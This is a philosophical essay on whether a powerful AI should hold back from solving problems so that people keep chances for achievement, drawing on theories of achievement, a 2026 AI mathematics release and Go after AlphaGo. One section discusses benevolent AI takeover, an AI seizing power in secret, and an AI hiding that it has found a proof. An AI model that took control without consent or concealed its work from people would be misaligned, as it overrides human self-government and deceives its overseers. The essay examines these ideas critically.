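# Should a powerful AI leave people problems to solve? The value of achievement as a reason to hold back

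## The question and the argument for holding back

Philosophers often list achievement among the things that make a life go well, along with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. An achievement in this sense is something difficult that a person brings about through their own effort and competence. Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day be able to do most of the difficult things people now do, but it is not obvious that it should do them all. Suppose a mathematician has worked on a conjecture for forty years and an AI proves it overnight. If the AI hands over the proof, everyone learns the answer, but the mathematician loses the chance to find it. Some people who work on AI safety hold that a powerful AI with good values would leave some difficult work to people, even work it could do better.

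OpenAI faced a similar choice in the autumn of 2026, though the decision lay with its staff, not the model. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company announced that a model it had begun to train on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, and that it was discussing internally how best to tell mathematicians. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results by the count in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI has since retracted some of them because of mistakes, according to CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, but many mathematicians still saw the release as a loss. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, compared his group's work to a slow archaeological dig, and the release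 to a company dynamiting the site and handing over the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved for the years she had expected to spend thinking about her problem, not for its answer.

### The terms

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. A bus ticket has only instrumental value, while an afternoon with an old friend plausibly has final value. Achievements can have both kinds. Someone who repairs her own bicycle after a weekend of failed attempts has a working bicycle, and she has also done something hard.

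A needed problem, such as a burst pipe or a disease, is one whose solution matters whoever solves it. A chosen challenge, such as a crossword, is a difficulty that someone takes on for the sake of overcoming it. Few people mind if a plumber fixes their pipe, but a crossword is spoiled if someone else fills it in. Mathematics is hard to place. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász notes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that people developed large parts of it because they found the questions beautiful and challenging, and that many of the results later proved to have practical uses.

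### The argument in five steps

The argument for holding back runs as follows.

1. Achievement has final value.
2. That value requires that people's own effort make the difference.
3. An AI that solves everything removes the chances for people's effort to make the difference.
4. No substitute makes the loss good, and the gains do not outweigh it.
5. So an AI with correct values would leave people some problems.

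Anyone who claims that achievement has final value has to show that a life without it lacks something even when the same results come about another way. Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, compares a scientist whose efforts lead to a cure for a rare disease with the same scientist spending her days watching television, or trying to find the cure and failing. The successful life seems better for her, and not only for the patients. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good for a person, will say that it is better for her only if she enjoys it more. Dietz sets their view aside without refuting it. Those who accept the final value of achievement explain it in different ways. Perfectionists, for instance, attribute it to the good of exercising distinctively human capacities.

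Mathematicians give this premise less support than their distress might suggest. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026), a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If that is right, solving problems has only instrumental value, so the best response to a machine's proof is to help people understand it, and there is no reason in principle to leave the conjecture open. Cédric Villani, one of the signatories, holds that the path matters more than the conclusion, according to Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026). He could mean that working through a problem produces understanding, or that it is good in itself. Only the second reading would support the argument.

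The premise about making the difference is ambiguous. It may mean only that a person's own effort produces the result, or it may require counterfactual dependence, meaning that the result would not have come about without the person. Dietz thinks the stronger condition matters especially for well-being. If you help your nephew with homework he would have finished just as quickly alone, in one sense you contributed nothing. Dietz also imagines that the gods let Sisyphus's boulder stay at the top of the hill, as a stone for a temple, and send Heracles, who could easily push it up alone, to help. Sisyphus may still push the boulder himself, but the temple no longer depends on him.

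An achievement does not have to make a difference that anyone needs. On the philosopher Gwen Bradford's definition, which Dietz uses, an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in a product or goal. Climbing Everest counts, although nobody needs a person on the summit. A defender who uses this weaker reading can cite the climber as an obvious case of valuable achievement, but an AI that cures every disease does not threaten her achievement. On the stronger reading, which requires making a difference, the AI does threaten something, but the defender must then argue that making a difference has final value of its own. It would be a mistake to use the climber to show that achievement is valuable and Sisyphus to show what the AI would take away, because the two examples rely on different readings.

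In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Harvey Lederman (2026), a philosopher at the University of Texas, asks whether Alexander Fleming's life would have been worse if an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before him. He thinks not, because Fleming relieved great suffering and the alien did not. So being first has no great value in itself. But the alien never shared its penicillin with people. If an AI had given them the cure before Fleming found it, he would not have relieved that suffering, which is the achievement Lederman credits him with.

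An AI could remove every chance for achievement only by solving every problem, and in mathematics nothing can do that. In a post of 8 September, Tao (2026) pointed out that there is no upper limit to how hard problems get and that some are undecidable, so problems too hard for AI certainly still exist. He added that nobody can see where they begin. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies to a similar fear that a solved problem can bring into view questions that nobody could formulate before. This is true, and it was a good reply when people got to work on the new questions first, but it is weaker against an AI that can answer those too. A defender of the argument needs to show only that too few worthwhile problems remain that people can solve and machines cannot. In the extreme case, which Bostrom (2024) calls post-instrumental in *Deep Utopia*, nobody needs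 human effort for any practical purpose.

The weighing is where I expect most readers to part company with the argument, and Lederman does so himself.

He grants that the end of needed work would cost people something of value, since working to meet others' needs is good in itself. But he denies that it would be a loss on balance, because he thinks most work is bad for those who do it. He also sees a kind of narcissism in regretting the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. John Tasioulas, a professor of ethics at Oxford, is more sympathetic to the argument. In Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, he calls achievement arguably the core intrinsic value of work, but he too would give up the achievements of bomb disposal if a robot could do the job. A defender of the argument therefore has to weigh the value of achievement against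 the harm of leaving each problem unsolved, and also show that challenges people choose for themselves cannot replace what would be lost.

Holding back can hurt people even in pure mathematics, where delay seems harmless. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results OpenAI released, but adds that mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology. CNA's commentary describes one example, compressed sensing, a piece of mathematics from the mid-2000s that lets MRI scanners build an image from far fewer measurements, so many patients spend less time in the machine. Holding back that result for twenty years would have denied patients this benefit, which nobody could have foreseen.

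Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a problem left on purpose still gives people what they would have lost. Dietz doubts this. If Athena sends Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake, the temple then depends on Sisyphus, but the move still seems futile to Dietz. He proposes that the value which contributions add to the world depends on what everyone in it brings about together, and together they build the same temple with or without Heracles. Dietz admits that this proposal is ambitious. A defender of holding back could also reply that, on Dietz's own account of well-being, Sisyphus does now make a difference with his life as a whole, and that an AI might care about how Sisyphus's life goes as well as about the temple.

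### Four ways of holding back

An AI holds back when it chooses not to do something it could do, so that people can do it. That covers at least four policies:

- leaving decisions to people, while advising them or carrying out what they decide;
- leaving a given problem unsolved;
- solving a problem and not revealing the solution;
- not being present at all, so that nobody can call on it.

A reason for one of these need not be a reason for another. For example, *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that perfect execution solves problems of means but does not settle which ends are worthy or whether a decision has standing. That is a reason to let people choose the ends, but not a reason to leave them a disease to cure. An AI that made no decisions but cured every disease on request would fully satisfy this argument, even though it would leave medical researchers with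 nothing to do.

AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group that OpenAI consulted, distinguishes between leaving problems unsolved and keeping solutions secret. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, but also to release responsibly any significant results they do produce. These requests are consistent because the group, according to The Indian Express, worries about a two-tier system in which the companies outpace everyone else, and secrecy would make that worse.

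OpenAI says that its model has settled part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics underlying particle physics, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof unpublished while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. That reason for withholding it will no longer apply once somebody has checked the proof, whereas a concern for achievement would favour withholding even a proof that was certainly correct. Withholding a proof also does little to protect achievement if people know the proof exists. Daily Maverick reports Tao's remark that one cannot unhear a spoiler, and news that a proof exists is already a partial spoiler. To protect the search fully, the AI would have to hide that it had found a proof, so anyone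 who cares about honesty may prefer that it never look for one.

The most demanding policy is for the AI to be absent, and the stronger reading of the premise about making the difference favours it. Suppose an AI leaves a disease to human researchers but would step in if they failed. Then a cure will come whatever they do, and their work affects only when it comes. For the cure itself to depend on them, the AI must be either gone or prepared to let them fail. An AI's presence can also change what people do before it solves anything. In his September post, Tao observed that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* examines the case of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who blamed Go-playing programs for his loss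 of the will to compete, although he could still play other people.

### Benevolent takeover and the right to decide

In a benevolent takeover, an AI takes control of human affairs without people's agreement, in order to make those affairs go better. Good values do not obviously rule this out. An AI that aimed at what is best for people, and could govern better than they do, would seem to have a strong reason to govern.

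The argument for holding back offers a reply based on the AI's own aims. If the human good includes achievement, it includes something that nobody can supply for someone else. An AI can give a woman a finished bridge, but it cannot give her the achievement of building it. Past some point, then, doing more for people would produce less good, and an AI that maximized human good would stop there. The reference entry *Fun Theory* states the assumption behind this argument, which is that challenge is one of many things people need for a fulfilled life, and that a future that maximized any one of them would probably be very unpleasant. The assumption also limits the reply, since the entry lists pleasure and love too, and an AI would have to weigh challenge against them.

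An AI could also leave people some problems and still take over. It could seize every government on Earth and leave people mathematics, mountaineering and half of medicine. The five steps become an objection to takeover only if we add that governing themselves is among the achievements people should keep.

The more familiar objection to AI takeover is that people have a right to decide for themselves, even where they would decide badly. *SpecEval* (2025), a work on testing whether AI models follow written rules of behaviour, includes a sample question from a user who asks whether it would be bad if superintelligent AI took control, given that it would probably decide better. The answer marked as good cites human autonomy, the diversity of people's values and the need for democratic oversight. Achievement is a good to weigh against other goods, so the need to prevent enough suffering could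 outweigh it, whereas a right, as most of its defenders understand it, limits what anyone may do to bring about the better outcome.

The two considerations can also conflict. If the mathematician with the forty-year conjecture asks for the proof, respect for her choice is a reason to give it to her, but concern for her achievement may be a reason to refuse. If a whole country votes, freely and with full information, to let an AI do everything, following the vote respects the right but gives up the achievements. And an AI that took power in secret, then supplied its subjects with worthwhile problems, might preserve achievement while violating the right entirely.

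Complaints about real systems often mix the two. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM 2026). Taken literally, this is a complaint about consent. Aaronson answers it by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those new identities. His reply is an argument against a right of veto, because mathematicians have never needed one another's permission to prove a theorem. It does not address Chu's regret about the years she had hoped to spend thinking, which did not depend on anyone having a right to them.

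## The climber and the helicopter: what makes achievement valuable

Two people stand on the summit of Mount Everest, one after climbing for weeks and the other after a helicopter ride. They have the same view, and being there is of little use to either, but only the climber has achieved anything. Philosophers who write about achievement often start with this example because it separates a result from how someone reached it. If the climber has something valuable that the passenger lacks, it cannot be the summit, since both reached it. An AI that could take people straight to almost any result would need to account for what the passenger missed.

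### Difficulty and the will

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarizes the account from her 2015 book *Achievement*. Most later writers start from this account, and Dietz borrows its definition. The definition requires difficulty and competence, which excludes an acorn growing into an oak, even though that is also a process that ends in a product. Difficulty depends on who is acting, so tying shoelaces is easy for most people but an achievement for a man with one arm.

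Bradford measures difficulty by effort alone. *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016) relays her counterexamples to the idea that complexity matters too. A conversation in one's native language is complex but easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead is simple but hard. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise a mild exertion that went on long enough would be more difficult than an hour of agony.

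Under the competence condition, someone who stumbles on a cure for cancer without knowing what she is doing has not achieved it. Bradford's test is roughly whether the person has enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring about the product, and building a robot takes more of these than tying a shoe. An achievement can involve some luck, as the discovery of penicillin did, but it cannot be due entirely to luck. Pritchard, in *Achievements, Luck and Value*, gives the example of an Olympic champion who wins because injuries keep all her rivals from competing. Her win would be no more of an achievement if an AI had quietly arranged for the rivals to stay at home.

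People usually try to avoid difficulty, so it is odd that it should be good. Bradford's explanation draws on perfectionism, the view that it is good to exercise certain human capacities. Perfectionists have long counted reason among these capacities, and she adds the will. An achievement takes effort, which exercises the will, and competence, which exercises reason. Bradford thinks that exercising both in a single process adds some value of its own.

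Bradford's main argument for giving difficulty this role is a comparison of two novelists. Smith writes a novel with the usual mixture of frustration and enjoyment. Jones writes one that is equally good, but while writing it he loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the work agonizing. She thinks Jones has achieved more. Since the books are equally good, only the difficulty is left to explain the difference.

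A good product can add to the value of an achievement, but what Bradford calls its essential value, the value it has just by being an achievement, does not depend on the product. A schoolchild who solves a simple equation may therefore achieve something with as much essential value as a mathematician who finds a new proof, if both try equally hard. An AI could then take over all the world's useful work without any loss of essential value, as long as people kept struggling competently with something.

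### Jones's dog and Judith's chores

Jones's misfortunes also raise a problem for the account. If they made his achievement more valuable, then anyone who cared about achievement would have some reason to make other novelists miserable. Bradford can reply that the harm would outweigh this reason, but it is hard to believe that the death of a dog is good in even this one respect.

In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) uses a story adapted from Virginia Woolf to explain what has gone wrong. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to grammar school and then to the London theatre, and writes masterpieces. Judith has household chores and a husband she did not choose, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggles harder than her brother, then on Bradford's account her achievement has more essential value than his, and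 also more than the much better poems she would have written in an easier life. Hirji finds this hard to accept, especially from a perfectionist, because Judith never gets to use her gift fully.

Bradford replies to Hirji that our intuitions may not distinguish the essential value of an achievement from the value of what it produces. Perhaps we are only noticing that William's poems are better. Hirji therefore changes the case so that the siblings try equally hard. William's effort goes into drafting and revising, while much of Judith's goes into finding an hour to write and persuading herself that writing is not silly for her to do. Judith's obstacles are extrinsic to poetry, whereas the thin air on Everest is part of the climb.

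In her own proposal, Hirji drops the difficulty condition. She suggests that an achievement is a process ending in a product, where the person brings about the product competently and doing so tests the limits of one of their perfectionist capacities. She thinks these capacities plausibly include the will, practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability. On this view, Judith achieves a great deal in exercising her will but much less as a poet.

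This gives an AI a way to decide which difficulties to remove. If it did Judith's laundry, she would lose a chance to use willpower but gain a chance to write better poems, which she would lose if it wrote the sonnets for her. On Bradford's account, even doing her laundry would reduce the essential value of her poetry, unless she put as much effort into writing the poems as she used to put into finding time for them.

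### Plans and limits

Thomas Hurka thinks the value of an achievement depends on how the achiever's goals fit together. In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas' *Games and the Good*, he defines achievement as realizing a goal in the world, with a justified belief that one would do so. He thinks the best achievements involve many smaller goals that serve as means to larger ones.

Hurka illustrates this with a calculation he admits is artificial. Suppose someone reaches one main goal by way of two lesser goals, and each of those by way of two smaller ones. Every goal she reaches is worth one unit, plus one more for each goal that served as a means to it. The four smallest goals are worth one unit each, the two middle goals three each, and the main goal seven, for a total of seventeen. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only seven. If bad luck keeps her from reaching the main goal at the last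 moment, she loses its seven units and keeps the other ten. Hurka also allows extra value for variety, precision, and goals that extend over more time or more objects.

To reach the summit, a climber has to acclimatize, choose a route, fix ropes and wait for good weather, while a helicopter passenger only has to book a seat. Hurka can therefore explain why the climber achieves more. He has more trouble explaining the value of the sheer endurance that climbing takes. He concedes that the value of purely physical difficulty is unclear on his account, and wonders why we admire boxing and weightlifting but not pie-eating contests.

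Hurka also thinks that a good result can make the activity itself better. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, someone spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death, and his efforts were crucial, then his life's work was intrinsically better than it would have been if Venice had perished. For the same reason, freeing a nation from oppression is a better achievement than winning an equally difficult chess tournament. If Hurka is right, a defender of holding back can argue that people who no longer had problems that needed solving would lose something that no chess tournament could give them.

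Von Kriegstein (2017) agrees with Bradford that effort matters but thinks "effort" can mean two things. *Effort and Achievement* compares two political donors. One gives 31 million dollars, which is one per cent of his fortune, and the other gives 2,500 dollars, which is half of what he has. The first makes the greater effort in absolute terms, and the second makes the greater effort as a percentage of what he has. For physical and mental effort, von Kriegstein thinks the percentage matters more. This explains why swimming a thousand metres is more of an achievement for a nine-year-old than for Michael Phelps, since the child has to go closer to her limits. Absolute effort matters in a less direct way, by making success more likely.

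The percentage depends on how much effort a person had available. Von Kriegstein counts all the effort she could have spent between adopting the goal and the last moment she could reach it. If the goal has no deadline, that moment is her death. He accepts that someone who dies at thirty has therefore put more of herself into such a goal than someone who spends the same effort and lives to eighty. But then an AI that doubled the human lifespan would make many achievements smaller, and nobody should count this against longer lives. Percentage-effort may be a good way to compare two achievements, but it would be a strange thing to maximize.

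### Easy brilliance, pointless difficulty and difficult evil

A violinist may be so accomplished that he can play a Paganini caprice without strain. On Bradford's account, the performance is not an achievement for him, although it would be for most excellent violinists. Von Kriegstein agrees that ease does not make a success a greater achievement, and suggests that when we admire effortless success we are really admiring ability. Hirji disagrees with both. She thinks the violinist may be proud that the piece came easily, because the ease shows how far he has developed his skill. Bradford could say that the real achievement was the years of practice. But if the violinist injures his wrist just before the concert, he has done all the practice and still seems to have achieved less than if he had played. I think Hirji is right about this, because his achievement is unfinished if nobody ever hears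 the skill he developed.

Hurka can also count the performance as an achievement, since it requires precision and a long sequence of steps. But a player who has stopped thinking about his fingers may no longer pursue each movement as a goal.

Washing all one's clothes with a washboard is difficult but seems pointless. Bradford accepts that it is an achievement with some value, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. She thinks we still should not do it, because we have more valuable things to do, many of which are also achievements. Hurka could reply that most of the work repeats the same small goal, and he is inclined to deny that such achievements have significant value. Hirji could say that the washing tests stamina and willpower but not much else.

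Von Kriegstein's treatment of wasted effort suggests a different answer. He counts all of a person's effort towards an achievement except effort she believes makes no difference to her chances of success. If she wants clean shirts and knows that a washing machine would do just as well, scrubbing them is wasted effort unless she also wants to wash them by hand. Similarly, if a medical researcher knew that an AI would cure a disease on request, her work would be wasted as a way of getting patients cured, and would count only if her goal was for people to find the cure themselves.

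An art heist can take years of planning and great nerve. Bradford counts it as an achievement and accepts that much worse crimes count too. According to von Kriegstein's review, she holds that the process keeps its value, but that the product is bad and so is the combination of the two. She does not want to say that achievements with bad products have no value, because elaborate practical jokes would then have none. But on her view, a sufficiently impressive crime could still be good overall. Von Kriegstein objects that she rejected other proposals for having very similar consequences.

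Hurka offers a simpler solution, on which difficulty adds value only to activities with good or neutral aims. Von Kriegstein's measures of effort do not distinguish good aims from bad ones, so he would need a similar restriction. Hirji counts doing good actions for the right reasons as an exercise of practical reason, so she could say that a brilliant forger succeeds creatively but fails in practical reason. On Bradford's account, an AI that prevents robberies would have something small to regret each time, but on Hurka's restricted view it would not.

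### Good for the climber, or just good?

The climber's achievement may make her life go better, or it may simply be good that she did it, whether or not she is better off. Hurka takes the second view. Von Kriegstein, in another paper on theories of this kind, notes the disagreement and treats them as theories of well-being, which is the more common practice. Hirji leaves well-being aside, as does Karlan when he applies these theories to Go.

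In *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, Portmore argues that those who think achieving a goal adds to a person's welfare should also think it adds more when she has invested more in the goal. He measures investment by what she has personally sacrificed, not by how hard she has tried.

An AI that thought achievement was simply good would want as much of it as possible, and would so far have no reason to care who did the achieving. On Bradford's account, it might spread challenges widely, because anyone can try hard. On Hurka's, it might favour the few people who can carry out very complicated projects, or even itself. Hurka's calculation counts only goals, means and justified beliefs, and an AI that had these could cure a disease by a plan with thousands of steps. If that counted as an achievement, the AI might create more achievement by solving the problem than by leaving it to people.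 Perfectionists can avoid this conclusion by insisting that only human capacities matter, but they would then have to explain why.

If achievement is good for the achiever, the AI has to consider what each person would lose if it solved the problem first. Portmore's view would make it especially careful with the mathematician who has given forty years to a conjecture. It would have much less reason to worry about a problem that nobody has started on, or about a young researcher like Chu, whose sacrifices lie mostly in the future. The AI would therefore hold back in fairly few cases, and in fewer still as the people who had made such sacrifices retired.

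### The experience machine

If only the feeling of success mattered, an AI could supply it without leaving anyone a problem to solve. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he described in 1974, is the standard case against the view that only the feeling matters. The machine stimulates a person's brain to give her the pleasure of any activity she wants. She may think she is climbing Everest or discovering a cure for cancer, but she is doing neither. Nozick used the case to argue against hedonism, because he thought life in the machine leaves out something that matters.

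Hurka says that people in the machine lack "rational connection to reality", which has a theoretical side (knowledge) and a practical side (achievement). They have false beliefs about where they are, and they never reach their goals. The helicopter passenger is better off, since she is really on the summit and knows how she got there. An AI that secretly found a cure and let a researcher believe it was her own would put her somewhere in between, because the patients would really recover but she would be wrong about who had cured them.

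The case does not count against every kind of simulation. If someone plans a route up a simulated Everest, makes her own decisions and can fail, she has done something difficult, even though she has not climbed the real mountain. She exercises her will and reason much as a chess player does.

Von Kriegstein mentions that Roger Crisp, a hedonist, treats the value of achievement as one of the main objections to hedonism. A hedonist can admit that most people would refuse to enter the machine but deny that their refusal shows what is good for them. They may be afraid that it will break down, reluctant to abandon their families, or attached to the life they know. A hedonist can also explain why success seems to matter for its own sake. People who care about their goals often get more pleasure than people who aim at pleasure directly, so caring about success would be useful even if only pleasure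 were good.

Surveys give this reply some support. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in the machine, and to choose between staying and leaving. About half chose to stay when he told them nothing about their real lives, and nearly nine in ten did when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. In 2014 the philosopher Dan Weijers reported that a large majority refused to enter the machine in a version close to Nozick's, but a small majority chose the machine on behalf of a stranger who had already spent half his life in it without knowing.

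So attachment to the familiar seems to explain much of the usual refusal, which makes the refusal weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once assumed. Real success could still have value, since someone who prefers a pleasant illusion to prison may still think she is giving something up. The surveys are stronger evidence against the claim that real achievement is very valuable, because many people seem willing to trade it for comfort.

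### From the climber's good to the pilot's reasons

Even if the climb is valuable and no mere feeling could replace it, it does not yet follow that the helicopter pilot should do anything. The climber knows she could fly and climbs anyway, so the helicopter's existence takes nothing from her. If the pilot carries tourists to the top all day, the summit will be crowded, but she can still climb it. He takes the climb from her only if he puts her aboard. If he does that against her will, she can object that he had no right to, without appealing to the value of achievement.

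An AI that can solve a problem is like a parked helicopter, but when it does solve the problem, it can take more from other people than flying someone else to the top takes from a climber. A mathematician can leave a published proof unread and look for her own. If she finds one, her work may be just as difficult and competent as if no proof had been published, so on Bradford's account it keeps its essential value. But she can no longer be the person who settles the question. A medical researcher cannot do even this much, because once an AI has cured every patient, she has nobody left to treat, whether or not she reads about the cure.

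To get from the value of achievement to a reason for an AI to hold back, a defender therefore needs three premises, in addition to the claims about substitutes and costs:

1. The value of a person's achievement gives reasons to others, and not only to her.
2. The AI's solving the problem would take that value away.
3. If the AI held back, people would take up the problem and have a reasonable chance of solving it.

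The first premise is easier to accept for an AI than for the pilot. If achievement is simply good, everyone has some reason to promote it. If it is good for the achiever, others have reason to promote it only insofar as they have reason to promote her welfare, and a stranger may not have much reason to keep mountains difficult for her sake. But the AI in this argument is benevolent, so it cares about her welfare. It also cares about everyone else's, and Bradford says that obligations to others often give us stronger reasons than achievement does. Hurka (2019) lists pleasure, understanding and love as goods alongside achievement.

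Whether the second premise is true depends on what makes achievement valuable. If it is effort, a cure for one disease removes one occasion for effort and leaves many others. If part of the value comes from producing something good, as in the Venice case, the cure takes that part away. Von Kriegstein's account also counts against an AI that merely stands ready to step in. He thinks success is a greater achievement the more a person's actions raise its chances, which is why nobody gets much credit for making sure that Vermont votes against the Republican presidential candidate. With such an AI in reserve, a cure is almost as certain as that result, so people's work does little to raise its chances. The climber's case is different because her goal is to climb the mountain, which a rescue helicopter cannot do for her.

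The third premise is easy to overlook, but leaving people a problem gives them only a chance at an achievement. If they fail, they get neither the achievement nor a solution, although on Hurka's calculation they may keep some value from the smaller goals they reached along the way. Solving the hardest problems would be the greatest achievement, but people are also least likely to solve them. An AI that held back for the sake of achievement would therefore do better to leave people moderately difficult problems, and it would need to know a good deal about what they could manage.

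## Go and mathematics after machines overtook people

Programs have played the board game Go better than any person since 2016, and by the autumn of 2026 AI models were settling questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Two people can still play a new game of Go that no program has already won. But once an AI settles a mathematical question, no person can be the first to settle it. An AI might therefore have a reason to hold back in mathematics but not in Go.

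### Lee Sedol's complaint

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. The win surprised people because Go is much more complex than chess for a computer. Earlier chess programs searched through possible moves and relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. AlphaGo also searched, but it used machine learning to choose its own strategies.

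Lee Sedol retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the number one player through frantic efforts, he would not be at the top, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan notes that Lee may also have had political reasons for leaving Korean professional Go, but he is less interested in Lee's motives than in whether the complaint is a good one. He finds that it contains several distinct complaints.

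The most natural reading is that Lee was mourning the loss of his chance to be the greatest Go player of all. Karlan thinks being the greatest has some value, but very little. If there were only five Go players in the universe, all untalented, one of them would be the greatest, but this would hardly matter. And if two brilliant players played a long series of games and the same one always won by the slimmest margin, nearly all the value would be in the games, which both of them played.

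Karlan also doubts that AlphaGo belongs in the ranking. A fighter jet could easily beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, but being the fastest human sprinter is still a great achievement. AlphaGo did not find Go difficult in any obvious sense, and it probably lacked the beliefs and reasons that competent action requires. So on most theories of achievement, its wins were not achievements. This argument may not apply to later AIs, since Karlan sees no reason in principle why a machine could not be an agent, and an AI that plans a long proof is a better candidate than AlphaGo was. His point about the five untalented players does not depend on this argument.

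The comparison with the jet is imperfect because a Go program can show a champion that the move he was proudest of lost him the game, whereas the jet doesn't show that Bolt ran badly. Someone who sees Go partly as a search for the best move may feel that the program has supplied the answer. Lee seems to have felt something like this. In 2024 he told The New York Times that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality in Go, and that much of this had disappeared since AI arrived. He could have made that complaint even if he had never cared about being number one.

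Karlan's best reply is that the distinctively human capacities perfectionists value need not be unique to humans. If we met aliens who could reason and exert their wills as we do, it would be no less worthwhile for us to develop our own reason and will. The same should be true if we build a machine that reasons better about Go. A beautiful move that a player finds for herself is still an exercise of her creativity, even if a program would also have found it. Other people may be less impressed by the move, but their admiration did not make it an achievement.

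The entity also turned out to be beatable. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program stronger than any professional, by slowly surrounding groups of stones without the program detecting the danger. Researchers had used another program to find this weakness, and a decent human opponent would have seen the threat. The wins did not make Pelrine the greatest player, and they probably did not give Lee back what he had lost, which suggests that Lee's complaint was not only about whether somebody could beat the machine.

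### How people played afterwards

Machines might also spoil achievement by making it too easy. If anyone can memorize a program's recommendations, playing a good opening might become no more impressive than reciting a poem. Karlan thinks this worry would be serious only if players were already close to the limits of human ability. If they are not, the best players will learn from the programs and do things that were too hard for earlier champions.

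He cites chess, where programs have been stronger than people for more than twenty years. People still compete for large prizes, online play is more popular than ever, and players have borrowed new openings from the programs. When slower games produced too many draws, many players turned to faster ones. But Jason Polak, commenting on Lederman's essay, thinks the world championship has become less interesting because computers have made very technical preparation more useful. He thinks this is why some players have taken up a version in which the pieces start in random positions. Both may be right, since a popular game can still lose something its best players valued.

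Go offers better evidence, because researchers have measured how well professionals played before and after machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, professionals played significantly better once superhuman programs existed. They also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these moves became more closely associated with good play.

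This is evidence against the idea that professionals gave up or stopped improving, but it is weaker evidence that they became more creative. If a player memorized a new move from a program, the move would count as novel the first time he used it, and it would get a high score for quality because it was scored by the same kind of program. The study also had no comparison group of players without access to programs, because every professional lived through the change at the same time.

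*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Choi and colleagues, compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after a strong Go program became publicly available. Players improved most in the early part of the game, when a move's consequences are hardest to work out. They made fewer and smaller mistakes, and their moves came to resemble the program's. Lee has a point here, because a generation that learns its openings from the same program may play better and also more alike. That is a reason for players to train differently, but making the program worse would not help them.

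Karlan's own main worry is unequal access to the machines. He expects that rich players will train with powerful AI and that poorer players will no longer be able to compete with them. He says he would be very surprised to see free programs with anything like AlphaGo's computing power in the near future. Unequal access matters more in Go than in a pursuit like playing the violin, because a Go player's chance of winning a title falls when her rivals improve.

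He was too pessimistic about Go on this point. KataGo is free, and it can beat any professional while running on an ordinary gaming computer. Choi and colleagues also found that less skilled professionals gained more from the program than the best ones did, and that younger players gained more than older ones. Superhuman Go programs therefore seem to have narrowed the gap between the best professionals and the rest, but widened the gap between younger and older players. The players who lost most were probably those like Lee, who had spent decades learning to be the best before the programs arrived and were least likely to benefit from them.

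### Open problems in 2026

Mathematics has no tournament for comparing people with machines, so researchers have used lists of unsolved problems. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Some had gone unsolved only because nobody had tried very hard, so in August 2026 the research organization Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős's problems, to choose those that seemed most difficult and interesting. He chose 68, each of which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved it.

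Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five models did on 68 problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours. The models had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. When Epoch AI gave Astra more attempts and more money, it solved three others, at a total cost of over 220,000 dollars. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. However, one of Astra's successful runs cost only 47 dollars.

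By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list, many of them through OpenAI's October release. A mathematician who read the results on 1 September and started work on a problem that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve might have seen another model solve it five weeks later. People therefore cannot easily protect their chances of discovery by choosing problems that machines have not yet solved.

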